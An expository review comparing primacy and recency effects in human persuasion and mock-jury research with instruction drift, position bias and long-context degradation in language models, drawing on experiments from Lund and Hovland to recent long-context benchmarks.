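# Order effects in persuasion and instruction drift in language models

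## What order effects are and how a language model reads a conversation

An order effect is a difference in the outcome when the same items come in a different order. For example, a juror who hears the prosecution's evidence first may reach a different verdict from a juror who hears the same evidence in the reverse order. Psychologists have run experiments on order effects for about a century, mostly with speeches, written arguments and lists of words. Something similar can happen with language models, the systems behind chatbots. If a user tells a chatbot never to use bullet points, the chatbot might start using them again within the next forty ordinary messages. In both cases, the question is how much the first item still affects the outcome by the end.

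Lawmakers have had to guess how order affects people, and their rules differ. In US federal criminal trials, the prosecution gives its closing argument, the defence responds and the prosecution rebuts, so the prosecution speaks last. German law gives the defendant the last word. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested the effect of order on mock jurors, 221 in one study and 332 in another. The jurors judged a man whose employer accused him of stealing from the company safe. They read the evidence on a screen, one piece at a time, with no way to go back, and the order varied between groups. The jurors gave evidence more weight when it came late.

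In a recency effect, an item has more influence, or people recall it better, when it comes later than when it comes earlier. In a primacy effect, the earlier position has the advantage. Both definitions compare an item with itself in another position. Suppose jurors who hear the prosecution first and the defence second put the probability of guilt at 70%. This result alone doesn't show a primacy effect, because the prosecution may have had the better case. Identifying the effect requires a second group that hears the defence first. If that group puts the probability at 80%, the effect is recency, because the prosecution gained from going last, even though it came out ahead in both orders. If G(PD) is the average guilt rating when the prosecution goes first and G(DP) is the average when the defence does, primacy means G(PD) > G(DP) and recency means G(PD) < G(DP).

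### Remembering a message and believing it

Retention is how much of a message a person can still recall or recognise. It is separate from how far the message changed their opinion, and order can affect one without affecting the other.

The oldest results concern recall. Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people remember the first and last items of a series best and the middle ones worst, which gives a U-shaped curve. In *The Impact of Television Advertising*, Krugman (1965) reported the same curve for commercials in blocks of four and took it as a sign that viewers learn advertising much as they learn nonsense, without involvement.

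Results are less consistent for connected statements. *The Effect on Attitudes and Retention of Message Order in Controversial Material* (Welden, 1961) compares two early experiments. Jersild wrote 70 biographical statements about one person, shuffled them into ten arrangements, and found that people recalled the first three far better than the last three. Ehrensberger used 52 statements about the people of an unfamiliar country and found that the last statements were recalled better. Welden guesses that people lost interest as the biography went on but grew more interested as they learned about the country.

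The order in which people hear information can affect their opinions and their memory differently. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, concluded from the persuasion experiments of the time that putting a statement first makes it easier to believe but no easier to remember. *Affect and Memory* mentions several experiments in which people's impressions of a stranger depended more on the traits they heard first, although they remembered the traits they heard last better.

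Welden's own experiment separates the two outcomes in another way. Students who already approved of fraternities and sororities received a speech with equal time for and against them. Those who got the favourable half first ended up more favourable than those who got it second. Both groups retained more of the favourable half, and order made no detectable difference to how much more. (Among students who started out hostile, order had no effect on opinion either, but that group did not stay hostile, which spoils the test.)

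The same caution applies to models, because a chatbot that can repeat a rule on request may still break it in the next answer. Testing whether a model recalls a rule is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it follows the rule.

### From a law to a set of conditions

Research on order in persuasion began in 1925, when the psychologist F. H. Lund measured college students' attitudes to a controversial issue and then gave them both sides of it. Their opinions moved towards whichever side came first and did not move all the way back after the second. Lund argued from this for a "law of primacy", which did not hold up. Lawson (1968), in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, gives the formal version, in which the side presented first changes opinion more than the side presented last, "all other factors being equal".

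That clause matters a lot, and in Lund's case it was doubtful. The messages came from an instructor, and students may have worked harder to learn the first thing their teacher told them. Lund also computed no significance levels, as Welden notes.

Cromwell found the opposite in 1950. *The relative effect on audience attitude of the first versus the second*, which grew out of a Purdue University dissertation, used recorded speeches rated equally effective. The second speech had the greater influence, whether it argued for or against the proposition.

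When two experiments give opposite results like this, the likely explanation is a variable that neither experimenter controlled. Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale looked for such variables in *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). In one of the studies, Hovland and Mandell tried to repeat Lund's result. Half the subjects got the arguments in favour first and half got the arguments against first, with a questionnaire after each side. Cohen reports that some groups showed primacy but most showed recency. Hovland and Mandell speculated that Lund's students had felt more pressure to learn the first message and had then committed themselves to the opinion they gave after it.

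The rest of the volume examines when each position wins, rather than which one wins overall. Stating an opinion publicly between the two sides protected the first side's influence, but stating it anonymously did not. When a single text described a stranger as introverted and then as extroverted, or the reverse, readers relied more on whichever description came first, unless the experimenter warned them about first impressions. Hovland also concluded, in a passage that Krugman quotes, that order matters more among people with "relatively weak desires for understanding". Two years later, Miller and Campbell showed that delays between the speeches and before the test could shift the advantage to either speech.

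So there is no single human result to compare language models with. Anyone making a comparison has to specify which human experiment they are using and know fairly exactly what a model does with a conversation.

### What the model has in front of it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. The text the model can read when it produces the next token is called the context window, which has a maximum size. For LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, the limit was 4,096 tokens. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports limits of between 128,000 and a million tokens for current frontier models.

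Underneath the interface, a chat is one long document. It opens with the system prompt, a set of instructions that usually comes from the developer and that the user may never see. Then come the turns, a turn being one message from the user or from the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write out what the model receives before its *i*-th reply as

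[*s*, *a*₁, *b*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ]

where *s* is the system prompt, each *a* is a message from the other party and each *b* is one of the model's own earlier replies. An ordinary chat has no separate store of memories behind this. Whatever the model "remembers" of the conversation is in that sequence, and its own past answers are as much a part of the input as the instructions are.

Attention is the operation by which the model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. At the current position the model forms a vector called a query, and for every token so far it has a vector called a key. The score of token *j* is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors. The model then turns scores into weights:

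weight of token *j* = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far

Finally, it adds up information from all those tokens in proportion to their weights. A model does this many times, in parallel units called heads and in successive layers, and each head has its own weights.

The attention weights in a head sum to one, so any weight on new tokens leaves less for the old ones. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 10% of the weight in a 1,000-token chat and 1% in a 10,000-token chat. Real heads do not spread it evenly, and a small weight on the right token may be all the model needs. An old instruction could lose influence as its share of attention shrinks, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does and whether this is the reason.

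All of this happens again for each new token, so in effect the model rereads the system prompt at every step. (In practice the software stores the keys of earlier tokens, along with the information attached to them, to avoid recomputing them. Gamage points out that the shortcut saves time without changing the attention weights.)

The comparison with jurors is weaker here, because the mock jurors of Engel and colleagues saw each piece of evidence once and had to remember it, while a chatbot that breaks a rule usually still has the rule's exact text in its context window. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) finds models departing from their brief in conversations of only six turns, the longest of which filled 6.3% of the window, and concludes that forgetting cannot be the explanation. That is right if forgetting means losing the text, but a model may still make poor use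 of text it has, which people often call forgetting too.

### Position bias, long-context degradation and instruction drift

Researchers have separate names for the ways text in a conversation can fail to have its intended effect, and distinguishing them is useful because they require different tests.

Position bias is a change in a model's output caused only by where an item appears in the text. To detect it, a tester moves the item and keeps everything else the same, including the total length. For example, the tester can ask a model which of two essays is better, then swap their order and check whether the model picks a different essay.

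Long-context degradation is a fall in a model's performance as the text gets longer while the task stays the same. To test for it, an experimenter keeps the question and the passage that answers it unchanged and adds pages around them.

Instruction drift is a decline in a model's compliance with an instruction that is still in the context window and that nobody has withdrawn. The term describes the behavior, whatever its cause. Drift could result from position bias, if models neglect text that is far back, or from long-context degradation. It could also have another cause, such as a model imitating its own earlier replies, so that one slip makes the next more likely.

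The condition that nobody has withdrawn the instruction matters because a user can withdraw it without saying so. Someone who asks for a cheap plan and four messages later asks for something grander may have changed their mind, and a model that goes along is arguably doing its job. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* accepts that such changes of mind may explain part of the effect it measured, but argues that they are probably not the only cause, because different models behaved differently on identical prompts. This argument is suggestive at best, since models could also differ in how readily they treat a late request as a change of plan.

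### Why the two literatures are hard to compare

Persuasion researchers test for order effects by presenting the same two messages in different orders. In a well-balanced design, each message comes first for half the subjects, and everyone gets the same amount of material and is tested at the same point. Any difference between the groups must then come from order or chance.

Studies of drift nearly always keep the instruction at the start of the conversation. Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". The conversations ran for eight rounds of one message from each side, or sixteen turns in total. To test compliance at a given round, they replaced the partner's message with a fixed probe question and scored the answer with a short program, which for the French prompt was a language detector. Compliance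 fell over the rounds.

By the eighth round, the system prompt is further back, the whole text is longer, and the model has seven of its own replies in view, some of which may already have strayed from the instructions. These changes happen together, so we cannot tell from the fall in compliance which of them is responsible.

Some newer designs partly separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of the amount of text. Gamage delivered eight formatting rules in a policy file at turn 2 and tested them at six points between turn 5 and turn 25. In one version, the model also received descriptions of twenty extra software tools, roughly 10,000 tokens in all. Failures rose with the amount of text (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), while the coefficient for the number of turns was negligible (p = 0.78).

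Length alone doesn't explain the effect either. Gamage also tested two of the models with neutral padding in place of the tool descriptions. The padding was slightly longer but did less harm, and Gamage attributes 62–100% of the effect in those models to the descriptions' content. The role of distance remains unclear. Gamage treats the added text as pushing the rules further away, but many chat formats place tool descriptions before the first message, where they lengthen the text without coming between the rule and the reply.

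*SEQUOR* (2026) tests how well models follow instructions in conversations of up to 50 turns, and changes the instructions midway. Accuracy declined when models had to keep following constraints from earlier turns, but average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level when new constraints replaced the old ones. A long conversation therefore does not in itself stop a model from following a rule. The age of the rule seems to matter more, but a new rule is also closer to the reply the model is writing, and the model has not yet written any replies that break it.

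In Hovland and Mandell's experiment, the second message also argued against the first, whereas none of the later user messages in Gamage's conversations opposed the rules. Most just asked the model to continue its investigation.

A true counterpart to the persuasion experiments would take one fixed transcript, place the same rule near the beginning in one version and near the end in another, and test both at the same final turn. The experimenter would have to write the model's earlier replies in advance, because a model that has been given a rule writes different replies from one that has not. If the model followed the late rule more often, that would be a recency effect in the strict sense. Drift alone does not establish one, because compliance with an early rule can fall over a long chat even if placing the rule later would not have improved compliance.

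## How delay decides which of two speakers persuades

Miller and Campbell explained the effect of delay by forgetting. They took the idea from Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how well he could relearn them after different intervals. *Mathematical modeling of human memory* recounts that he was his only subject, and that he lost much of what he had learned quite soon, after which the loss levelled off. Miller and Campbell supposed that the persuasive strength of a message falls along a curve of the same shape. On their account, someone who has heard two opposed messages leans towards whichever is stronger when they judge, and leans further when the difference is bigger.

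### Four arrangements of two speeches

Two intervals matter in this model: the gap *g* between the messages, and the delay *d* between the second message and the judgement. Let *f*(*t*) be the strength of a message *t* weeks after someone hears it. At the judgement the first message is *g* + *d* weeks old and the second is *d* weeks old, so

lean towards the first side = *f*(*g* + *d*) − *f*(*d*)

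In an invented example, a message's strength after *t* weeks is *f*(*t*) = 100/(1 + 1.5*t*), so it is 100 when fresh, 40 after one week and 25 after two. If two lawyers speak back to back and the jurors vote at once, both speeches are at 100 and cancel out. If the jurors vote a week later, both have dropped to 40 and still cancel out. If the speeches are a week apart and the jurors vote right after the second, the first is at 40 and the second at 100, so the later speaker leads by 60. If the jurors wait another week to vote, the strengths are 25 and 40, and the lead is only 15.

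The zeros are approximate. Even in a back-to-back trial, the first speech is perhaps an hour older than the second, and that hour matters because the curve falls steeply at first. The model therefore predicts a small recency effect when the vote is immediate and practically none a week later.

What it cannot predict is primacy. The first message is always the older one, and *f* only goes down, so *f*(*g* + *d*) is never larger than *f*(*d*). Giving one side a better case doesn't help. Suppose the prosecution's speech starts with strength *a* and the defence's with strength *b*, and each keeps the fraction *f* of its strength as time passes. The lean towards guilt is *a f*(*g* + *d*) − *b f*(*d*) when the prosecution goes first, and *a f*(*d*) − *b f*(*g* + *d*) when the defence does. Subtracting the second from the first gives the effect of order:

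(*a* + *b*) × [*f*(*g* + *d*) − *f*(*d*)]

This is zero or negative whatever *a* and *b* are. Two messages that fade in the same way can produce recency or almost nothing.

The later speaker's lead shrinks as the jurors wait only because forgetting slows down over time, so the newer speech loses strength faster than the older one. If people forgot a constant amount each week, the lead would stay the same, at least until they had completely forgotten the earlier speech. The model therefore predicts separately that the recency effect grows with the gap between the speeches and that it shrinks with the delay before judgement, and an experiment can confirm one prediction without the other.

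Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) point out in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* that Miller and Campbell could predict primacy only by also assuming that the first message decays more slowly than the second. Suppose the first message follows 100/(1 + *t*), so that it stands at 50 after a week and 33 after two, while the second keeps the old curve. If the speeches are back to back and the audience is tested a week later, the first side leads 50 to 40. With these curves, primacy appears whenever the gap between the speeches is less than half the delay between the second speech and the test.

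### The vaporizer trial

Miller and Campbell tested this with a damages suit over a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they edited the court transcripts to put all the plaintiff's material in one long block and all the defendant's in another. They then set each of the two intervals to either zero or one week. The table shows their results next to the invented curves, and positive numbers mean the first side had an advantage.

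| Gap between sides | Delay before judgement | Both sides fade alike | First side fades more slowly | Miller and Campbell's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 | No order effect |
| None | One week | 0 | +10 | Primacy |
| One week | None | −60 | −50 | Recency |
| One week | One week | −15 | −7 | No order effect |

The fourth column matches the results well, but this gives the model little support, since the numbers are invented and the model assumes slower decay for the first message in order to account for primacy. Sources also describe the first row differently. LibreTexts reports no order effect when the two sides came back to back and people judged at once, while Pratkanis and colleagues summarise the immediate result as a win for the second message. Either result fits the model, which allows a small recency effect in this case.

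A rival explanation of the primacy is that, without a gap between the messages, the first disrupts the processing of the second. Smith describes the 1959 hypothesis this way in the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*. If people took in less of the second message, the first side should be ahead even in an immediate vote, whereas unequal decay should put it ahead only later, as the second message fades faster. Miller and Campbell found primacy after a week but not before, which fits unequal decay better.

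Chester Insko used the vaporizer trial again in 1964, as did Warner Wilson and Howard Miller (not the Miller of 1959) in 1968. Pratkanis and colleagues cite both as replications of the delayed primacy effect, but neither experiment's results support it. LibreTexts, drawing on the 1959 study, advises speaking first if the other side follows at once and the decision comes later. That advice therefore has less support than it seems to. Its advice to speak last when there is a gap between the speakers and the decision follows immediately is safer, though possibly for reasons that have little to do with the gap.

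### Where memory and opinion come apart

Wilson and Miller's experiment was the most demanding test of the three. They divided 320 students among 32 combinations of conditions, an average of ten each, and varied how often the students heard the material as well as its order and timing. They also measured retention and opinion separately, so they could check both steps of the model, that time weakens memory and that the weaker memory then changes opinion.

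The first step held. Retention followed the pattern that a forgetting curve predicts.

The second step mostly failed. A gap between the two sides should have made recency in opinion much larger, as in the invented example, where the later speaker's lead grows from 0 to 60. Wilson and Miller found practically the same recency with a gap as without one (the two scores were 16 and 17).

Even an extremely steep forgetting curve would not reconcile the model with these results. If a speech lost nearly all it was going to lose within the hour, a further week would make no difference, and the later speaker would do as well without a gap as with one. But then the gap should not have affected retention either. It changed how much the students remembered but not their opinions, so most of the last speaker's advantage must have come from something other than forgetting during the gap. Engel and colleagues'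 finding that mock jurors gave late evidence more weight within a single sitting supports the same conclusion.

Across the students, opinion correlated with retention at only .28. Squaring that gives about .08, so differences in retention account for roughly 8% of the differences in opinion. A correct model could still yield a correlation this low across individuals, because students differ in their sympathies before reading and a quiz on the contents of a trial is only a rough measure of "strength". The missing effect of the gap is harder to reconcile with the model, because it concerns group averages, where such differences largely cancel out.

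Smith writes that the data for the memory hypothesis were mixed and that memory by itself did not strongly predict persuasion. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty varied how often people met a message. According to *Repeated Messages*, they found a correlation near zero between the number of arguments people recalled and how far their attitudes changed. Attitude change did correlate with the thoughts people had in response to the message. This suggests that people's opinions depend less on the arguments they remember than on what they thought of those arguments when they heard them. Later theories of elaboration were based on this idea.

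A defender of the model can reply that memory for content is the wrong measure of a message's strength. Pratkanis and colleagues argue roughly this. They suggest that people may remember perfectly well that they heard a message while its effect on their evaluation fades, and they appeal to the idea of separate memory systems for events and for meaning. The low correlations would then not count against the model. But if strength is not retention, researchers can only infer a message's remaining strength from the opinion it is meant to explain, so they can draw two decay curves to fit almost any result.

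### Hearing the same side again

Wilson and Miller's most useful finding may be that students who heard a message three times were no more persuaded immediately afterwards than students who heard it once, but the effect of the message decayed more slowly.

The two groups started from about the same level of persuasion and moved apart later, so repetition slowed the decay by any reasonable measure. Comparisons of forgetting rates are often ambiguous when the starting levels differ. If one person learns eight facts and another learns four, and each forgets two, they have lost the same number of facts, but the first has lost a quarter of what they learned and the second has lost half.

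Johnson and Watkins (1971), in *The effects of message repetitions on immediate and delayed attitude change*, support this with a longer interval. They had subjects hear a persuasive message once or five times, from a source of high or low credibility, and measured attitudes immediately and four weeks later. Repetition helped the attitude change last, particularly when the source was credible.

In the invented curves, repetition flattens the slope without changing the starting height. If one hearing gives 100/(1 + 1.5*t*) and three hearings give, say, 100/(1 + 0.5*t*), both start at 100, but after a week the first stands at 40 and the second at 67. A lawyer would therefore gain nothing by repeating an argument if the jurors voted immediately, but would gain a good deal if they voted a week later. Repeating only the first side could also produce the delayed primacy that equal curves rule out.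 In a similar 1980 experiment, which Pratkanis and colleagues cite, David Ronis had people spend extra time studying one of two opposing messages and found a delayed persuasion effect.

Cacioppo and Petty found that as a message was repeated, negative thoughts about it first became less common and then more common again, which they attributed to tedium or resistance. A decay curve can't account for that later increase, because if forgetting were the only factor, another hearing could never make a message less persuasive.

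### Later evidence on delay

Hardly anyone seems to have repeated the full four-way design since 1968, and there appears to be no meta-analysis of delay with two opposed messages. The nearest large body of work is on the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive some time after people hear it. The message typically comes with a "discounting cue", which is information that undermines it, such as a note that its source is unreliable. If the cue counts as a short second message on the other side, the sleeper effect looks a lot like Miller and Campbell's delayed primacy.

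Pratkanis and colleagues make this comparison after 17 experiments. The last involved 400 students, and all but a control group read a magazine article against the four-day work week. Some also read a note, placed before or after the article, in which the editor reported that new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. The experimenters measured opinions immediately and telephoned the students about six weeks later, reaching 294 of them.

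When the corrective note came after the full-length article, it removed nearly all of the article's immediate effect, but six weeks later these students had moved towards the article's position (p < .01). When the note came first, the article had a moderate effect at first, which then declined slightly. Students who read the article without the note were the most persuaded at first, but had lost a significant part of that effect by the sixth week.

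The note had more immediate influence when it came after the article, and the order also determined whether opinion rose or fell afterwards. Pratkanis and colleagues attribute the rise to differential decay, meaning that the note's influence faded faster than the article's. At six weeks, only 8.4% of the students could correctly recall what the note had said.

This isn't a clean test of position, though, because the students were told to read each paragraph of the full-length article twice and underline the main point. A short note was always likely to fade sooner than a thousand words studied that way. But the note's brevity can't fully explain the result, since the note was just as brief when it came first and no delayed rise followed. Pratkanis and colleagues suggest that readers who already know an article is suspect argue against it as they read, so the article and the objection form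 a single unit in memory.

The forgetting approach requires listeners to store the effects of the two messages separately, because otherwise those effects can't decay at different rates. If a listener weighs both sides immediately and remembers only the conclusion, delay should do little to change the balance between them. Pratkanis and colleagues therefore list, among the conditions for delayed primacy, that listeners do little to integrate the messages when they hear them and that the first message decays more slowly.

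The sleeper effect is real but small. In the other 16 experiments, which covered many consumer and policy topics, the average effect was only .065 standard deviations when the cue came after the message, and slightly negative when it came before or alongside the message. The effect for the work-week article was .30, but that was a single topic with a six-week delay. In their meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín found that persuasion increased over time when both the message and the cue had a strong initial impact. The increase was greater among people with more ability or motivation to think about the message, and when the cue came after it. This broadly supports differential decay, although a forgetting curve doesn't account for the role of thinking.

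When studies leave a substantial gap between opposed messages, the last one usually persuades more, as in the third row of the vaporizer trial. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) review experiments and observational work on political communication and conclude that recency generally prevails, other things being equal. When people encounter competing messages at different times, the earlier arguments become less accessible in memory, and they give the latest more weight.

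Results from mock trials are less consistent. *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, a set of studies from 2021, presented the same strong and weak pieces of evidence in different orders. Guilty verdicts were more common when a strong piece came last, and there was no primacy effect, even in a further study designed to look for one. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure adequately. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial and found primacy. A forgetting model does little to explain this disagreement unless the trials differed in their delays.

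*Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* found the switch from recency to primacy that Miller and Campbell were looking for, though unequal forgetting probably did not cause it. People read news stories for and against a defendant before the trial. While they were reading, the latest stories had more influence on which side they thought was ahead, but their eventual verdicts showed primacy. Unequal forgetting would produce this pattern, but the study also found primacy in how far people distorted the stories as they read them. The early stories were therefore already affecting how people read the later ones, which gave the first side an advantage that did not require forgetting.

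*Learning about causal relations that change over time* provides some independent support for the idea that a first item lasts better when all the items come close together. It tested people's memory for a series of 24 episodes. They remembered the first better than the middle ones when the series ran over a short timeframe, but not when it ran over a long one. If speeches behave the same way, Miller and Campbell's slower decay for the first message should hold for back-to-back speeches and disappear when there is a gap between them. However, these were memories of single events, and Wilson and Miller's data give reason not to infer opinions from memory.

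### What forgetting would predict for an early instruction

An instruction at the start of a chat corresponds to the first message, and all later text competes with it in some way. Applying the persuasion model to a chat requires a substitute for elapsed time, and the obvious ones are the number of turns and the amount of text. Elapsed time itself doesn't work because a language model gets exactly the same text when a user returns to a chat left open for a week.

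Pratkanis and colleagues' computer experiments offer a human precedent for this. They measured delay by the number of screens a person had to respond to between a message and the question about it, all within an hour. Their earlier work with the same method had found that persuasion decayed quickly when many messages came in quick succession, especially on similar topics. These conditions resemble a long chat much more closely than a week's wait between two lawyers does.

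If drift were pure forgetting, compliance with an early rule should drop fastest soon after the rule appears and then level off. It should drop even if no later message opposes the rule, and filler should reduce it as much as any other text of the same length. Gamage's results count against this last prediction, because neutral padding did less harm than slightly shorter tool descriptions. Interference would explain that better than simple decay if the tool descriptions compete with the rules in a way the padding doesn't.

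If a later request conflicts with the rule, the request should have its greatest advantage when the model answers immediately. Unrelated text after the request should reduce that advantage, because the request's influence is still fading faster than the rule's. The rule should never become the stronger of the two unless something besides its age makes it fade more slowly. Stating the rule three times at the start should make no difference to the first reply but a growing difference to later ones. A reminder late in the chat should work because it is recent.

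A falling share of attention would produce only part of this pattern. If a model spread its attention evenly over the text, a rule's share would fall steeply and then flatten as the chat grew, much like Ebbinghaus's curve. But a conflicting request of the same length would get the same share wherever it appeared, so this dilution could weaken an early rule without giving a later request any advantage over it. A recency effect would also require the model to favour newer text, which can be tested by measuring how models retrieve facts from different places in a long input.

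The forgetting account also predicts that recall and compliance fail together. A model that breaks a rule at turn 40 should have trouble stating it at that point, and conversations with worse recall should have more violations. An experimenter can check this by copying the conversation at that turn, then asking the model to state the rule in one copy and do ordinary work in the other. If the model states the rule correctly in the first copy but breaks it in the second, the failure occurs somewhere between recalling the rule and applying it. Wilson and Miller's students departed from the theory at the same point.

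## How well language models use text from different places in a long context

To follow an early instruction, a model has to find it among everything that came later and then use it. Psychologists have long studied this kind of retrieval in people, mostly with lists of words. They read out a list, ask people to recall as many words as they can in any order, and plot how often people recalled a word against its position in the list, which gives the serial position curve.

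Bennet Murdock's 1962 version of the experiment, with lists of 10 to 40 words, became the standard. People recalled the first three or four words well and the last few best of all. Recall of the words in between was lower and roughly even. With longer lists, people recalled a smaller share of the middle words, but the steep rise in recall at the end barely changed.

Four years later, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz gave people lists of 15 words and, on some trials, made them count aloud for up to 30 seconds before recalling the words. The longest delay eliminated the recency effect but not the primacy effect. The usual explanation is that the last words are still in a short-term store, which the counting clears, while the first words have been rehearsed more and have reached a longer-lasting one.

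Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) point out in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* that the curve is usually flatter when people only have to recognise words than when they have to produce them.

A language model can fail to use an item from a long text for at least three reasons. The item may be in a position the model uses poorly, the text may be too long, or other items may be similar to it. Early experiments focused on position.

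### The item's position

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested position bias by giving models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and changing only that document's position. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the document with the answer came first, 54% when it came tenth and 63% when it came last. The model answered 56% correctly with no documents, so providing the answer in the middle of the context did not improve its accuracy.

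In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) ran something closer to a human memory experiment. The model read up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then a couple of unrelated sentences, then the beginning of one of the facts again. An answer counted as correct if the right noun was the most probable one. GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), produced a clear U-shaped curve. Every model in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and the smallest showed no recency.

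The curve also changed with longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best on the most recent text, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. So the U shape was never a fixed property of language models. (Its origin is a separate question. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper is also called *Lost in the Middle*, produced the curve by training models from scratch on recall tasks.)

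By 2025, a word's position in a short list no longer affected whether models recognised it. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and two much smaller open models 12-word lists, then tested which words they recognised. All three models recognised every word from the lists.

This result is weaker evidence of a difference from people than it looks. People's scores also vary less with position in recognition tests, and a score of 100% at every position would hide any advantage of position that a harder test might reveal. The same problem affects a second test, in which the model studied 120 words and sometimes solved arithmetic problems before answering. It recognised all the studied words with or without the arithmetic. Counting removed the recency effect in Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, but the model showed no recency effect that the arithmetic could have removed.

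### What models can now find, and what they do with it

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model has to find a single fact planted in a long text. This is now largely a solved problem, and *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) describes the basic test as saturated for recent models. Performance still drops sharply when models have to find many facts scattered through the text, and models still rely heavily on shared wording between the question and the relevant passage.

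*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested multi-item retrieval by hiding 16 needles in novels of 8,000 to a million tokens and asking for each one. At a million tokens, the better methods of picking the next token retrieved 73–78% of the needles, while pure random sampling retrieved 48%. Both results were at the same high temperature, a setting that gives improbable tokens a bigger chance.

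The gap arises because the model becomes less certain as the text grows. The entropy of its first answer token, a measure of how widely the probability spreads, rose from 0.02 to 0.37 nats. If only two tokens were possible, the likelier one's probability would fall from 99.7% to about 88%. Software that always takes the likelier token would give the same answer in both cases, but software that samples according to the probabilities would now go wrong about one time in eight. A longer text can therefore make a model less reliable at retrieving an item well before the item becomes impossible to find.

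Newer benchmarks require models to reason about information in a long context as well as find it. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses one called AA-LCR, which has 100 questions about sets of real documents, averaging roughly 100,000 tokens per set. No passage states the answer directly, so a model has to combine evidence from several documents and reason in steps.

How much context Qwen3-8B, a small open model, can use depends on the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on three tasks at up to about 28,000 tokens, with 30 trials at each length. The model retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly at every length. Its score for finding the most common words in the text fell to 90% at the longest length. Its score for following a variable through six steps, where each value depends on an earlier one, had already fallen to about 30% at 16,000 tokens.

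Bigger models follow a similar pattern on harder material. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The leading models did quite well on several baseline tasks, but performance collapsed as the tasks became harder. The inputs were already long in the easy versions, so length alone can't explain the collapse.

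Some apparent failures of long context can have mundane causes, such as a limit on output length. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on counting items in texts of up to 100,000 tokens. At the longest length, with one item to find, the model was right in 22 of 30 trials when it answered directly and 14 of 30 when it reasoned first. But in 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning, the model reached the limit of 4,096 output tokens. Some of those responses were stuck repeating phrases, so a higher limit might not have fixed them all, but they would be indistinguishable from miscounts if only accuracy were reported.

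Chat experiments can instead overstate how well models use early text. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts or rules and then added hundreds of words of distracting text to every user message. GPT-4o kept all 12 for 142 exchanges, and a DeepSeek model kept them for 200. But GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word in its replies, so from then on it always had a recent copy to read from.

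### Length when the item is found

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models that can find a fact in a long text also reason with it as well as they do in a short one. They took short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge and inserted essays between the information and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem exactly, to tell a failure to find the text from a failure to use it.

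With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, about as well as with short inputs. But its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Performance improved somewhat but remained well below that on the short version. They then put the spaces before the information, which kept the information right next to the question at any input length. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% in Llama and 17% in Mistral, the other small open model they tested, so the distance between the information and the question can't be the whole cause.

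Their last variant tests the idea that old text loses influence because its share of attention shrinks. They blocked all attention to the filler, so the model attended only to the information and the question, as it would in a short prompt. The only difference was that the position numbers of the two were further apart. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding up three variables from a list still fell from 97% to 47%. A shrinking share of attention cannot explain that loss, because the filler received none.

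How far this extends to stronger models is less clear. GPT-4o added the variables perfectly at every length with blank filler, but lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on general knowledge at 30,000 tokens. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation in these models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the claim of perfect retrieval rests on the two small models. The large effects look more like a weakness of particular models at particular lengths than a general property of long text.

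When a model can retrieve the relevant information from a long context, a simple remedy is to have it first recite that information, then solve the problem from the recited text in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Interference from similar items

Most needle-in-a-haystack tests contain only one answer to the question, but conversations often contain several. For example, a user might give a delivery address and correct it twice, leaving all three versions in the context window. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older items disrupt memory for a newer one, and retroactive interference when the reverse happens.

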